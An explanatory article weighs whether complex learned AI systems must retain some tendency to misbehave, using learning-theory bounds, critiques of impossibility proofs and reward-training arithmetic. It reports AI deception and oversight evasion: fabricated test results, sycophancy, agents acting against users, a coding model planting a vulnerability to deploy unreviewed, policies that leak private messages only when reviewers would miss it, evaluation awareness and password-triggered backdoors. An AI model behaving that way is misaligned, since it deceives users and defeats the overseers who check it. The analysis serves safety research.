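# Whether complex learned systems must keep some tendency to misbehave

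## What is claimed to be unavoidable

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns its behaviour from data, and nobody writes out the rules it follows. It mostly keeps to its developers' policies and helps its users, but it occasionally acts against the intentions of both. For example, it may report the result of a test it never ran, or work around a restriction the user set. Some researchers hold that no finite amount of training can remove every such tendency from a large learned system. Others expect that developers can reduce the tendency until it no longer matters, or that a different kind of design could rule it out. They disagree partly because people use the word "unavoidable" for at least four different claims.

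### How a model gets its behaviour

The program is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) that together turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text, and the result is called the *base model*. A base model continues whatever text it receives. After a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as in an exam paper, because both patterns occur in the data.

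*Post-training* turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. Developers first train the model further on examples of good replies. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which each of the model's replies receives a score called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. In mathematics or programming, a checker can often compute the score. No such checker exists for honesty or tact, and people cannot rate millions of replies, so developers commonly collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second network, a reward model, to predict them. The reward model is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. The *specification* is whatever defines good behaviour for training, whether a reward, a statement of rules or a set of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically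 alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The tests cover only a sample of the situations the model will meet.

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The *support* is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a reply of ten tokens with a 1% chance each has a probability of $10^{-20}$ but is still in the support. Making an output rare therefore does not remove it from the support.

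How likely a system is to behave in a given way under given conditions is its *propensity* for that behaviour. Ability is a separate matter: most accountants could forge a signature. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, worked out a way to measure propensities that starts from this difference. More ability never lowers the chance of success at a task, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong for it. One of their test items offers 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a chance of 50%, or 500 dollars with a chance of 1%. The middle option pays most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5). An over-cautious model takes the first and a reckless one the last, even if both can do the multiplication. Write $\theta$ for the strength of the tendency, and $b_l$ and $b_u$ for the lower and upper limits of the band in which the task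 goes well. The chance of success is then proportional to

$$\sigma(a(\theta-b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u-\theta)),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and $a$ sets its steepness. The first factor is small when the tendency is too weak, the second when it is too strong.

The researchers used prompts to raise or lower the tendencies of six families of language models. The values they estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. These tendencies are therefore stable enough to measure, but they change with the model's instructions, so a figure for how often a model misbehaves means little without the conditions under which it was measured. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to further traits.

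### Deviance and mistakes

The dispute is about whether complex learned systems must keep some tendency towards *deviance*, which is behaviour that goes against what their developers and users intend. Deviance does not include mistakes made in carrying out those intentions. Hardly anyone doubts that learned systems will go on making such mistakes, as people do.

Distinguishing misalignment from a mistake seems to require a view on what a model "knows". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) classify harmful outputs by where the reason for them lies. They call a case misalignment if the reason lies in the model or its training, and a mistake if it lies in the surroundings and the model had no access to it. A joke about death that would normally be funny is a mistake when the user, unknown to the model, is at a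 funeral. So is a power cut caused by an agent running a grid that overloads a line without any information that the line needs maintenance. Flattery, however, is misalignment under this definition. In an experiment that Shah and colleagues cite, a model's verdict on an argument agreed 80% of the time with the view the user had just stated. The reason lies in the model, which has a habit of agreeing that human raters may well have rewarded.

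The test is broad, because a reason counts as internal if researchers could in principle predict it from the network's activity, even if the model could never put it into words. A loan-scoring system that marks down applicants from a minority group therefore counts as misaligned, although nothing in it resembles a motive. Other cases look much more deliberate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) knowingly acting against their users' intentions.

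Failures also differ in whether they repeat. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is error in the same direction on every run, as one would expect from a system that steadily pursues a wrong goal. Variance is error that differs between runs. In tests of models from 2025, variance made up a larger share of the error as the reasoning grew longer or the number of actions increased. Larger models in one family were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisier. Many of these errors were wrong answers on exams, so the proportions may not hold for misbehavior. The distinction affects what it means to say that a system "misbehaves on an input". An erratic failure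 may vanish when the user repeats the request, so the phrase has to mean that the system misbehaves on that input with some probability above zero, and a single run without misbehavior is only weak evidence against that.

### Four claims under one word

The *existence claim* is that the system misbehaves on at least one possible input. "Possible" covers every string that anyone could type, including those that nobody ever will. For example, a shop's customer-service model might have a single fault: it gives away a customer's address when a message contains one particular run of 300 nonsense characters. If the shop's contact form cuts every message off at 200 characters, the failing input still exists, but the fault will never show. Anyone who knows the fault and reads the form's code can confirm this.

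The *positive-rate claim* is that the probability of misbehaviour in actual use is above zero. This probability depends on the traffic as well as the model. If the shop raises its limit to 500 characters, the rate rises above zero as soon as there is any chance that a customer will send the string. An attacker who searches for the string raises the rate further, even though the model hasn't changed.

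A positive rate can still be as low as anyone likes. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 uses and each further round of training halves the rate. It falls to about one in a million after ten rounds and one in a billion after twenty, but never reaches zero. The positive-rate claim is therefore true of this model, but the *floor claim*, that nobody can push the rate below some level that matters, is false. There would be a floor if human raters could not spot one kind of fabricated answer, which made up one reply in 10,000, and kept rewarding it. More training with the same raters would not help, but better raters might, so anyone making a floor claim has to say which methods it covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that current techniques reduce failure rates, though not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. This is a floor claim limited to current techniques,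 and it covers honest errors as well as deviance.

The *certification claim* is that nobody can establish in advance that the system will not misbehave, even if it never would. Suppose two models answer ten million test prompts identically and without fault. One has been trained to misbehave when given a secret password of twenty lower-case letters. The other has no password and never misbehaves. There are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ possible passwords, so a tester who can only send prompts, at a billion a second, would need about 600 billion years to try them all. That tester cannot certify the harmless model, even though the existence, positive-rate and floor claims are all false of it. An inspector who can read the weights might do better, so anyone making a certification claim has to state which means of inspection are allowed.

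The claims are not fully independent. A floor above zero implies a positive rate, which implies that a failing input exists. Neither implication holds in reverse, and the certification claim implies none of the others. A known fault also doesn't rule out a useful guarantee. For example, if a program skips a safety check whenever a random-number generator returns one particular value out of a billion, nobody can certify that it never skips the check, but anyone who reads the code can work out how often it will.

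How much hangs on these differences is a matter of arithmetic. At a rate of $p$ per use, $n$ uses produce $np$ cases on average, so a rate of one in a million gives

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{9} = 1{,}000$$

cases in a billion uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the number of people who use general-purpose AI in their daily lives at almost a billion, which makes a billion uses roughly a day's traffic. A thousand needlessly flattering replies a day is a nuisance. A thousand wiped company databases a day would be intolerable, and an operator who could accept only one would need a rate of one in a billion. At one in a trillion, the same traffic produces a case about once in a thousand days. That rate is still above zero, and for some harms it would still be too high. The count alone can mislead when harm is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that rare extreme cases make up much of the total: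 999 trivial lapses and one disaster also come to 1,000 cases.

### Where the failures are said to come from

The problems claimed to be unavoidable are distribution shift, incomplete specification and the limits of verification. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. In a hypothetical case from Shah and colleagues, a coding model earns reward for each change to a program that human reviewers accept and deploy. The model could learn the goal of writing good code or the goal of getting changes deployed, and while reviewers look closely, both goals mostly lead to the same actions. Later the developers, pleased with the results, grant the model more permissions and review it less. A model that has learned the second goal can then slip in a vulnerability that lets it deploy poor code unreviewed. Developers cannot simulate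 every such change before release, and some of the search for failures happens afterward. OpenAI's alignment blog describes using reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, and to assess whether the chatbot had done something to cause it.

The specification in the coding example was also flawed, since the reward counted deployed changes when the developers cared about good ones. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that specifications will always be incomplete, because the possible violations are effectively infinite and training cannot list them all. On this account, a model penalised for inventing legal citations will go on to invent medical records. How much this matters depends on how far a model generalises from listed violations to unlisted ones.

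Limits of verification allow deviance to go undetected, though they do not cause it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes models that behave well in tests but become misaligned after a single harmless-looking training update. The researchers produced this fragility on purpose and do not claim that ordinary training does so. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) describe a problem that can arise without sabotage. Drivers slow down for a speed camera and speed up after it because they are fined only where speeding is detected. Training likewise penalises only the violations it detects, and good conduct in a test that is meant to look unobserved may come from *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

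### Who holds what

Yao (2025) makes the strongest claim in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, which argues that catastrophic failure is inevitable in any useful network, though its proofs are partly sketches. Baum and colleagues hold that easing the pressure on agents to complete tasks makes violations rarer but never impossible, and Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, holds that general guarantees are unattainable. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sets a target that could be met even if some tendency to misbehave always remains. He wants justified confidence that an AI will follow instructions on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, which he thinks will take significant scientific progress. David Dalrymple, Stuart Russell and other proponents of "Guaranteed Safe AI" want quantitative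 guarantees from a system that combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Baum and colleagues lean the same way for the gravest prohibitions, where they would make the system unable to take the forbidden action.

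## Proofs about learning from finite data

The simplest argument that training must leave something open is a count. Suppose a filter reads messages of 20 binary digits and has to label each one safe or unsafe. There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible messages. If people label 10,000 of them as training data, 1,038,576 stay unlabelled, and the data alone do not fix the label of any of these. The number of complete labellings that agree with the data is therefore

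$$2^{1{,}038{,}576},$$

which has more than 312,000 digits. Only one of these labellings is right about every message.

### What the count proves

Any given unlabelled message is safe under half of those labellings and unsafe under the other half, so whatever a learning method predicts for it is wrong under half of them. On average over all the labellings, every method gets 50% of the unlabelled messages wrong, the same as flipping a coin. Learning theorists call this the no-free-lunch theorem. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes the same point with an adversary. If the adversary picks each correct answer at random, the learner can only guess.

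The theorem also applies to spam filters, which work in practice. Its average gives every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings are noise, with no pattern that connects one message to another. Practical learners have strong built-in preferences, called *inductive bias*, among the functions that fit their data.

Such a preference can make an enormous difference. Suppose the learner considers only a billion rules, one of which is right, and picks any rule that fits 10,000 randomly drawn examples. A rule that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of all messages fits every example with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{10{,}000}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.28\%$, even a billion such rules give

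$$10^9 \times (1-0.0028)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.0007,$$

so the chance that any rule this bad survives is below one in a thousand. The learner almost certainly ends up with a rule that is wrong on fewer than 3,000 of the million messages, although it has seen under 1% of them. Ten times as many examples would cut the limit to about a tenth. A failing input may well still exist, but nothing here puts a floor under the rate. The calculation does need two assumptions: that the list contains the right rule, and that the messages in use come from the same source as the training examples.

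In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan applies the counting argument to language models. He compares two functions that a model might have learned: to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and lie after that. All data from before that date fit both. Arvan concludes that neither safety tests nor research on a model's inner workings can reliably show which function it has learned, because the evidence always covers a tiny part of the situations the model could meet. He thinks models can be made to behave adequately only by the things that deter people from misconduct, such as police and social practices.

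That date has passed, but a later one would work just as well. But the argument works against every prediction from experience. The record of a bank clerk who has been honest for 20 years also fits "honest until next Tuesday". Relying on police and deterrents has the same problem, because it assumes that people will keep responding to punishment as they have so far. If certification requires logical certainty, Arvan's argument succeeds for clerks as well as for language models, but it gives no reason to think the second function is likely.

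### Compliance that depends on being noticed

A learner with any preference for simple rules would have little reason to learn Arvan's arbitrary date. Baum and colleagues describe an alternative to good behaviour that training itself might favour. Their example is an email agent that negotiates a deal and must never disclose the private messages it handles. The agent might learn either of two policies, which are rules that map situations to actions. The unconditional policy never forwards private content, while the conditional policy forwards some when the deal has stalled and nobody would notice.

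*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) gives the first version of the argument, which rests only on the observation that reward reaches a model through records of scored runs. If two policies behave identically in every scored run, they earn identical rewards and training changes them in identical ways. Inductive bias alone then determines what the model does in unscored runs. This becomes a safety problem if, as the paper assumes, some deployment runs go unscored and a model can identify them better than chance. The paper leaves open whether inductive bias favours an unconditional policy, which behaves the same whether or not a run is scored, or a conditional one, which behaves differently in unscored runs. A preference for simplicity favours the unconditional policy because it doesn't need to detect scoring. A tendency to reuse abilities from pre-training favours the conditional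 policy because a pretrained model is already sensitive to context.

The later paper by Baum and colleagues adds a reason why training can favor a policy that misbehaves only under some conditions. Reviewers and reward models miss some violations even in scored runs, and a missed violation can earn reward. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 negotiations, with a reward of 1 for each closed deal. Honest bargaining closes 900. The other 100 close only if the agent leaks a message, and reviewers would notice the leak in 80 of them and miss it in 20. The unconditional policy, which never leaks, earns 900. A conditional policy that leaks only in the 20 where reviewers would miss it earns 920, so training makes it more likely. The paper's term for how strongly training rewards success at the task is *goal pressure*. If an honest report that the deal is stuck earned 0.9, the totals would be 990 and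 992. If it earned 1, the advantage would disappear.

The advantage also depends on how well the model can judge what reviewers will notice. Suppose each noticed leak carries a penalty of 10, and the conditional policy misjudges three of the 80 cases. It closes 23 extra deals but loses 30 in penalties, so it finishes on 893, below the honest policy. Baum and colleagues accept that the direction of the selection is fixed only insofar as the model's estimate tracks what reviewers notice, and that the size of the effect is an empirical question. They expect the estimates to improve as models become more capable.

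In reply to the objection that this is ordinary distribution shift, which developers can treat by collecting more varied data, Baum and colleagues argue that the usual remedies need samples from the new situations. Developers cannot sample unnoticed runs, because a run is no longer unnoticed once somebody records what the model does in it. They can stage runs that merely look unobserved. Misbehaviour in a staged run reveals the problem, but good behaviour counts in the model's favour only if it could not recognise the staging. Random audits make recognition harder, but the rule still amounts to an expected penalty. If auditors check one message in ten and the penalty is 20, the expected penalty for a leak is 2, which deters a leak worth 1 to the agent but not one worth 3.

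In their view, a written code of conduct does not avoid this problem, because scoring the model's behaviour also shapes how it responds to the code. A model that treats the code as binding and one that follows it only when it benefits from doing so behave the same wherever reviewers would notice a violation.

The argument establishes that behaviour alone cannot certify that a model complies when nobody would notice. It doesn't establish that any particular model fails to comply then, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. Evidence from inside the network could in principle settle the question, though they hold that no current method provides it.

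### Training in one place and use in another

When developers can at least collect inputs from the new situations, learning theory limits how much worse a system can do there. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then serves a new user. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ for the error of the filter $h$ on the old mail (the source) and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for its error on the new mail (the target). Their bound is

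$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12 d + \lambda.$$

The divergence $d$ measures how different the two kinds of mail look to the available filters. Take any two filters and compare how often they disagree on the old mail with how often they disagree on the new. Half of $d$ is the largest such difference. If one pair disagrees on 2% of the old mail and 7% of the new, and no pair differs by more, then $\tfrac12 d$ is 5%. The last term, $\lambda$, is the error of the best single filter for both domains, added up over the two. With an error of 0.1% in training and a best joint error of 0.2%, the error in use is at most

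$$0.1\% + 5\% + 0.2\% = 5.3\%.$$

On new mail, the learned filter's error is at most the best joint filter's error plus the rate at which the two filters disagree. That rate differs between old and new mail by at most $\tfrac12 d$, and on old mail it is at most the sum of the two filters' errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

An upper bound doesn't show that failure must occur. The filter with a ceiling of 5.3% might make no errors on the new mail, for instance if it correctly labels every message on which the other filters disagree. The bound is also hard to compute for a large model. When developers estimate $d$ from samples, the bound gains an extra term that grows with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the available filters can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million messages from each domain, at 95% confidence, this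 term is about 68 percentage points. With a billion messages from each domain, it falls to 2.6 points. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about them.

A classifier with no training errors can still fail in use, even when the two domains look alike. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with 2,000 houses along a road. All the training data come from even-numbered houses, where the right label is always 0. The system is then used on the odd-numbered houses, where the right label is always 1. Each available classifier picks a point on the road and labels everything before it 1 and everything after it 0. Any stretch of road contains almost the same share of the odd houses as of the even ones, so $\tfrac12 d$ is only 0.1%. The classifier that labels every house 0 makes no errors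 in training and is wrong about every odd-numbered house. This is consistent with the bound, because no available classifier does well on both sides of the road, which makes $\lambda$ 99.9%.

Their theorem covers every learning algorithm that gets labelled examples from the source but only unlabelled ones from the target. Even if every input has the same correct label in both domains, such an algorithm can fail when the only other assumption is that the domains look similar, or that some classifier works well on both. This is again a worst-case result. It rules out a general guarantee under those assumptions, but many actual shifts are harmless. Labelled examples from the target would also remove the obstacle, just as a few odd-numbered houses would reveal the mistake, but developers may have no such examples for the most dangerous situations.

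### How rare safe networks are

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Developers use machine learning because nobody can list all the rules for acting well in the world. But to teach a rule, Yao argues, they must supply comprehensive examples that mark its boundaries, and they would need the full list of rules to choose those examples. Yao calls this the Enumeration Paradox.

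The argument's weak step is its demand for comprehensive examples. People can often judge a case without being able to state the rule they are using, and a learner can extend those judgements to new cases. In the calculation with a billion rules, 10,000 labelled messages were enough to get over 99.7% of a million messages right, without anyone having to list the million. The paradox does show that examples alone don't logically guarantee perfection, but it doesn't determine how often a learner will make mistakes.

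Yao's geometric argument is meant to show that the safe settings have *measure zero* in the space of all possible settings of a network's weights. They would be like a line drawn on a dartboard, which contains infinitely many points but which a dart with an infinitely fine tip has no chance of hitting. Yao defines the margin as the distance between the network's inputs and the nearest point where its decision changes, and counts a network as safe if its margin is at least $\varepsilon$. Yao then supposes that the safe settings take up some volume, picks one of them, and argues that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can push its margin below $\varepsilon$.

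That last step fails because the margin changes continuously with the weights, which is an assumption of the proof. If the limit is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.3, every sufficiently small change leaves the margin above 0.1. The network is therefore surrounded by a small region of safe networks, and that region has volume. Only networks with a margin of exactly 0.1 can be made to fail by an arbitrarily small change. Even for those networks, completing the proof would require unsafe networks to fill a substantial share of the surroundings, and a single unsafe neighbour would not be enough.

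Even if perfectly safe networks had measure zero, developers would still want to know about nearly safe ones. Yao claims that the result extends to them, but the proof reverses an inclusion. Every network that errs on at most one input in 1,000 also errs on at most one in 100, so the stricter set lies inside the looser one. Yao puts the looser set inside the stricter one and so concludes that it too has no volume. Yao's assumption that the error rate varies continuously with the weights implies the opposite. If a single perfectly safe setting of the weights exists, all settings close enough to it have error rates below any chosen tolerance, and together they take up volume.

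Yao's own simulation sampled 50,000 random linear policies without any training, and 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. If such policies had measure zero, the expected number would be zero.

Rarity among random networks also says little about where training ends up. Yao argues that a training run traces a one-dimensional path, which will generically miss a thin enough set. But both the thinness of the safe set and the path's failure to meet it enter the proof as axioms. Training steers. A ball that rolls into a bowl heads for the lowest point, which has measure zero, and if each second halves its distance from that point, a ball that starts a metre away is within a thousandth of a millimetre after 20 seconds. It never arrives exactly. Whether real training steers towards safe behaviour in this way depends on the reward and on generalisation, and geometry alone can't answer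 that. (Yao's separate result on the cost of verifying a network is a certification claim.)

### Corner cases

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on rare failures, argues that fixing failures one at a time, as developers usually do, can't make a complex system reliable. Suppose engineers have fixed the common faults in a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, and the remaining failures come from unusual interactions among six subsystems. That gives $100^6$, or a trillion, places where failures can occur, though this figure counts the same six subsystems many times in different orders. Without the repeats, there are about 1.2 billion combinations, still far too many to patch. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts, and a patch for one interaction may not fix another.

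How much this matters depends on how often each failure occurs. If all 1.2 billion were equally likely, 10,000 patches would remove less than 0.001% of them. If instead the second most common fault occurred a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on, patching the 10,000 most common faults would remove more than 99.99% of all failures. One commenter on the essay made this objection, saying that possible failures may be numerous without being likely. The commenter added that actual failures of cars at the time looked more like mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one.

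The essay's author also doubted that anyone builds highly reliable software by fixing bugs until they stop appearing, rather than by using thorough tests and formal proofs. A commenter answered that the large technology companies do build complex software by fixing bugs as they arise. The author agreed, but pointed out that this software is full of bugs and that its makers would have gone out of business if one bug in a hundred had killed somebody. The two largely agreed that a product becomes useful once its failures are rare enough for its purpose, and that fixing bugs as they arise can achieve this for some purposes.

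The argument also assumes that each patch affects only the fault it targets. In a learned system, a training example changes weights that affect many inputs, so one correction can repair many related faults or create new ones. One commenter therefore expected an AI that generalises well to cope with the long tail of rare situations, as people often do after a short explanation of a task. The main counterargument, raised by the same commenter, is that a system might generalise its abilities to new situations without generalising its motivation to do what people want.

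### From safe situations to dangerous ones

The motivation problem is hardest in situations that are too dangerous to test. Carlsmith calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI could succeed in going rogue there, and calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can't give a model real control of a payment system to see whether it steals, so they have to infer what it would do from its behavior in safe situations.

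His proposal has four steps. Developers first make sure, using accurate checks, that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs. They then make sure that it isn't faking, which means manipulating the evidence about how it will behave later. Next, they study in depth how its behaviour generalises among safe inputs, until they can control this well enough to be justifiably confident about how it will behave on the dangerous inputs it will meet. Finally, they give it instructions that forbid going rogue.

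The second step matters most because, without faking, the shift from safe to dangerous inputs becomes an ordinary scientific problem, and developers can safely study similar shifts. They could train an agent to be honest with simulated accounts holding 100 dollars, then check whether it stays honest with accounts holding a million, or on a task with no accounts at all. If the honesty carried over in hundreds of such experiments, and researchers understood why, they would still be extrapolating to real money, but they would have evidence for doing so. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues showed that some assumption has to connect the two domains, and Carlsmith's programme amounts to a search for assumptions that hold.

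It also avoids the count at the start of this section. As Carlsmith notes in a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the AI has to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets.

Baum and colleagues would object to the second step because they argue that good behaviour can't show that a model isn't faking. Carlsmith doesn't rely on behaviour alone. His tools include interpretability (research on what happens inside a network), systems built so that people can follow how they work, and perhaps an entirely new approach to building AI. He regards the first three steps as deep unsolved problems and hesitates to call the proposal a plan. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether evidence from inside the model will become good enough.

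### Learners that can ask for help

A guarantee is possible if the learner doesn't have to act on its own guesses. Plaut and colleagues studied a learner that faces a long series of inputs and, at each one, either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action carries some chance of an irreparable error, which they call a catastrophe. They compare the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the series with the mentor's, and they want the learner to ask less and less often.

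Their first result is negative. In general, a learner that asks its mentor for help ever more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof is the no-free-lunch argument with a penalty for each error. It divides the inputs into many sections and flips a coin for each one to set which of two actions is safe, so the learner can't use an answer in one section to infer the safe action in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million inputs, and the learner has asked in only 1,000 of the sections. It has to guess in the rest and is wrong about half the time, which adds up to about 450,000 wrong guesses. With the numbers in their construction, each wrong guess carries an average risk of only one in 40,000, but the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is still only roughly one in 77,000.

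For their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. They also assume *local generalisation*, meaning that an action the mentor chose for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. Their algorithm keeps a score for each candidate policy, updates the scores from the mentor's answers, and usually follows a policy with a good score. It asks the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. The scoring keeps mistakes rare. Asking limits the harm from each mistake, because the algorithm acts alone only when the mentor has chosen the same action for a similar input.

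If a single number describes each input, and constants and slowly growing factors are left out, the bounds for $T$ inputs work out as follows:

| Inputs | Mistakes | Risk per mistake | Total added risk | Share of inputs on which it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3% |

The number of mistakes grows, but the total risk they add over the whole series falls towards zero. Finite experience alone therefore doesn't imply that a system must keep some tendency to misbehave.

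In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to learners that must also earn reward and whose actions permanently change their situation. Without help, such a learner can face two untried doors, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, with no way to tell them apart. With a mentor, its average reward approaches the mentor's and its questions again become rare. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor and let the learner decline to act when an input looks unfamiliar.

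These guarantees weaken quickly as inputs become more complex. Halving the bound on added risk takes about eight times as many inputs when each input is one number, and about two million times as many when each is ten numbers. Language models represent each token by thousands of numbers. The required simplicity is also hard to measure. One version of the theorem uses the *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) point out in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* that, given a common assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can approximate this number to within a constant factor. A crude upper limit is sometimes easy to calculate, though. For a billion candidate policies, the dimension is at most 29.

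The mentor must also be good, since the learner only comes close to the mentor's record. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it. Their algorithm also uses a fixed rule to decide when to ask the mentor. A language model that decides for itself might learn to ask only where reviewers would notice if it didn't, which is the failure Baum and colleagues describe. The guarantee would then require a separate program, outside the model's control, to detect unfamiliar inputs and call the mentor.

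## Proofs about the probability left after training

Proofs about finite data show which errors a learner could make, but not how often a trained model will make them. Language models allow a more direct calculation of that frequency because they generate words from explicit probabilities, and because a common form of reinforcement learning has a known mathematical optimum.

### Why no output has a probability of exactly zero

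At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called *softmax* converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. A power of $e$ is always positive. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that every token therefore has a positive probability, and so does every finite reply that the generation rules permit. If one of two candidate tokens scores 20 points below the other, its probability is about two in a billion. Only rounding could make it zero, and in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic that would take a gap of more than 100 points, because the smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$.

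Pre-training also discourages tiny probabilities. The error for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is 4.6 if the model gave that token 1%, 13.8 if it gave it one in a million, and infinite if it gave it zero. A model can't learn for certain which words will never follow a given text, so training leads it to spread a little probability over all words, as Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) explain in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*.

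Misbehaviour keeps more probability than this hedge alone would give it, because the training text is full of people lying and threatening each other. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, trace the misbehaviour of language models to this record. They use Alan Fiske's theory, which sorts dealings between people into sharing, hierarchy, balanced exchange and pricing. On their account, blackmail combines hierarchy with pricing, since one side imposes the terms and names a price for its silence, and it differs only in degree from the ultimatums and unequal treaties that fill the historical record. A model trained on that record learns when people resort to coercion as well as how. Training on human feedback then "primarily reweights" these patterns without deleting them, and Sornette and colleagues call the idea of full elimination "largely illusory".

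Their case is based on theory and analogy. It gives good reason to expect that a model starts out with a real propensity for deviance, but how much reweighting can reduce that propensity has to be calculated.

### What reward training does to the odds

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that when reinforcement learning maximises reward alone, a model gets the most reward by always giving the single highest-scoring reply, so its text loses variety. Developers therefore commonly penalise the model for moving away from the starting model, which is either the base model or a version already trained on example replies.

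Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the starting model gives reply $y$ to some prompt, $\pi(y)$ for the probability after training, and $r(y)$ for the reward. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the trained model's replies and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the starting model. The second average is the *KL divergence* between the two models, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Putting both terms under one average gives

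$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}\right]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. Training can't change $\beta\log Z$, so the optimum is reached when the last divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The new probability of each reply is therefore proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. An appendix to *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof line by line. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same optimum by another method and notes that it holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic checker.

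Suppose that 1% of the starting model's replies to a request report the result of a test that the model never ran, and that each such reply scores 5 points less than an honest one. With $\beta=0.5$, training multiplies the odds of a fabrication by $e^{-5/0.5}=e^{-10}$:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times e^{-10}\approx 4.6\times10^{-7}.$$

That is 4.6 in ten million, or some 460 cases in a billion such queries. Other values of $\beta$ give very different rates:

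| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Fabrications per billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $e^{-5}$ | 68,000 |
| 0.5 | $e^{-10}$ | 460 |
| 0.25 | $e^{-20}$ | 0.02 |

The rate is positive in every row, so the calculation supports the positive-rate claim. It doesn't support the floor claim, because a lower $\beta$ or a larger reward gap can push the rate below any chosen level. Sornette and colleagues are right that this kind of training only reweights, but reweighting can multiply the odds by $e^{-20}$.

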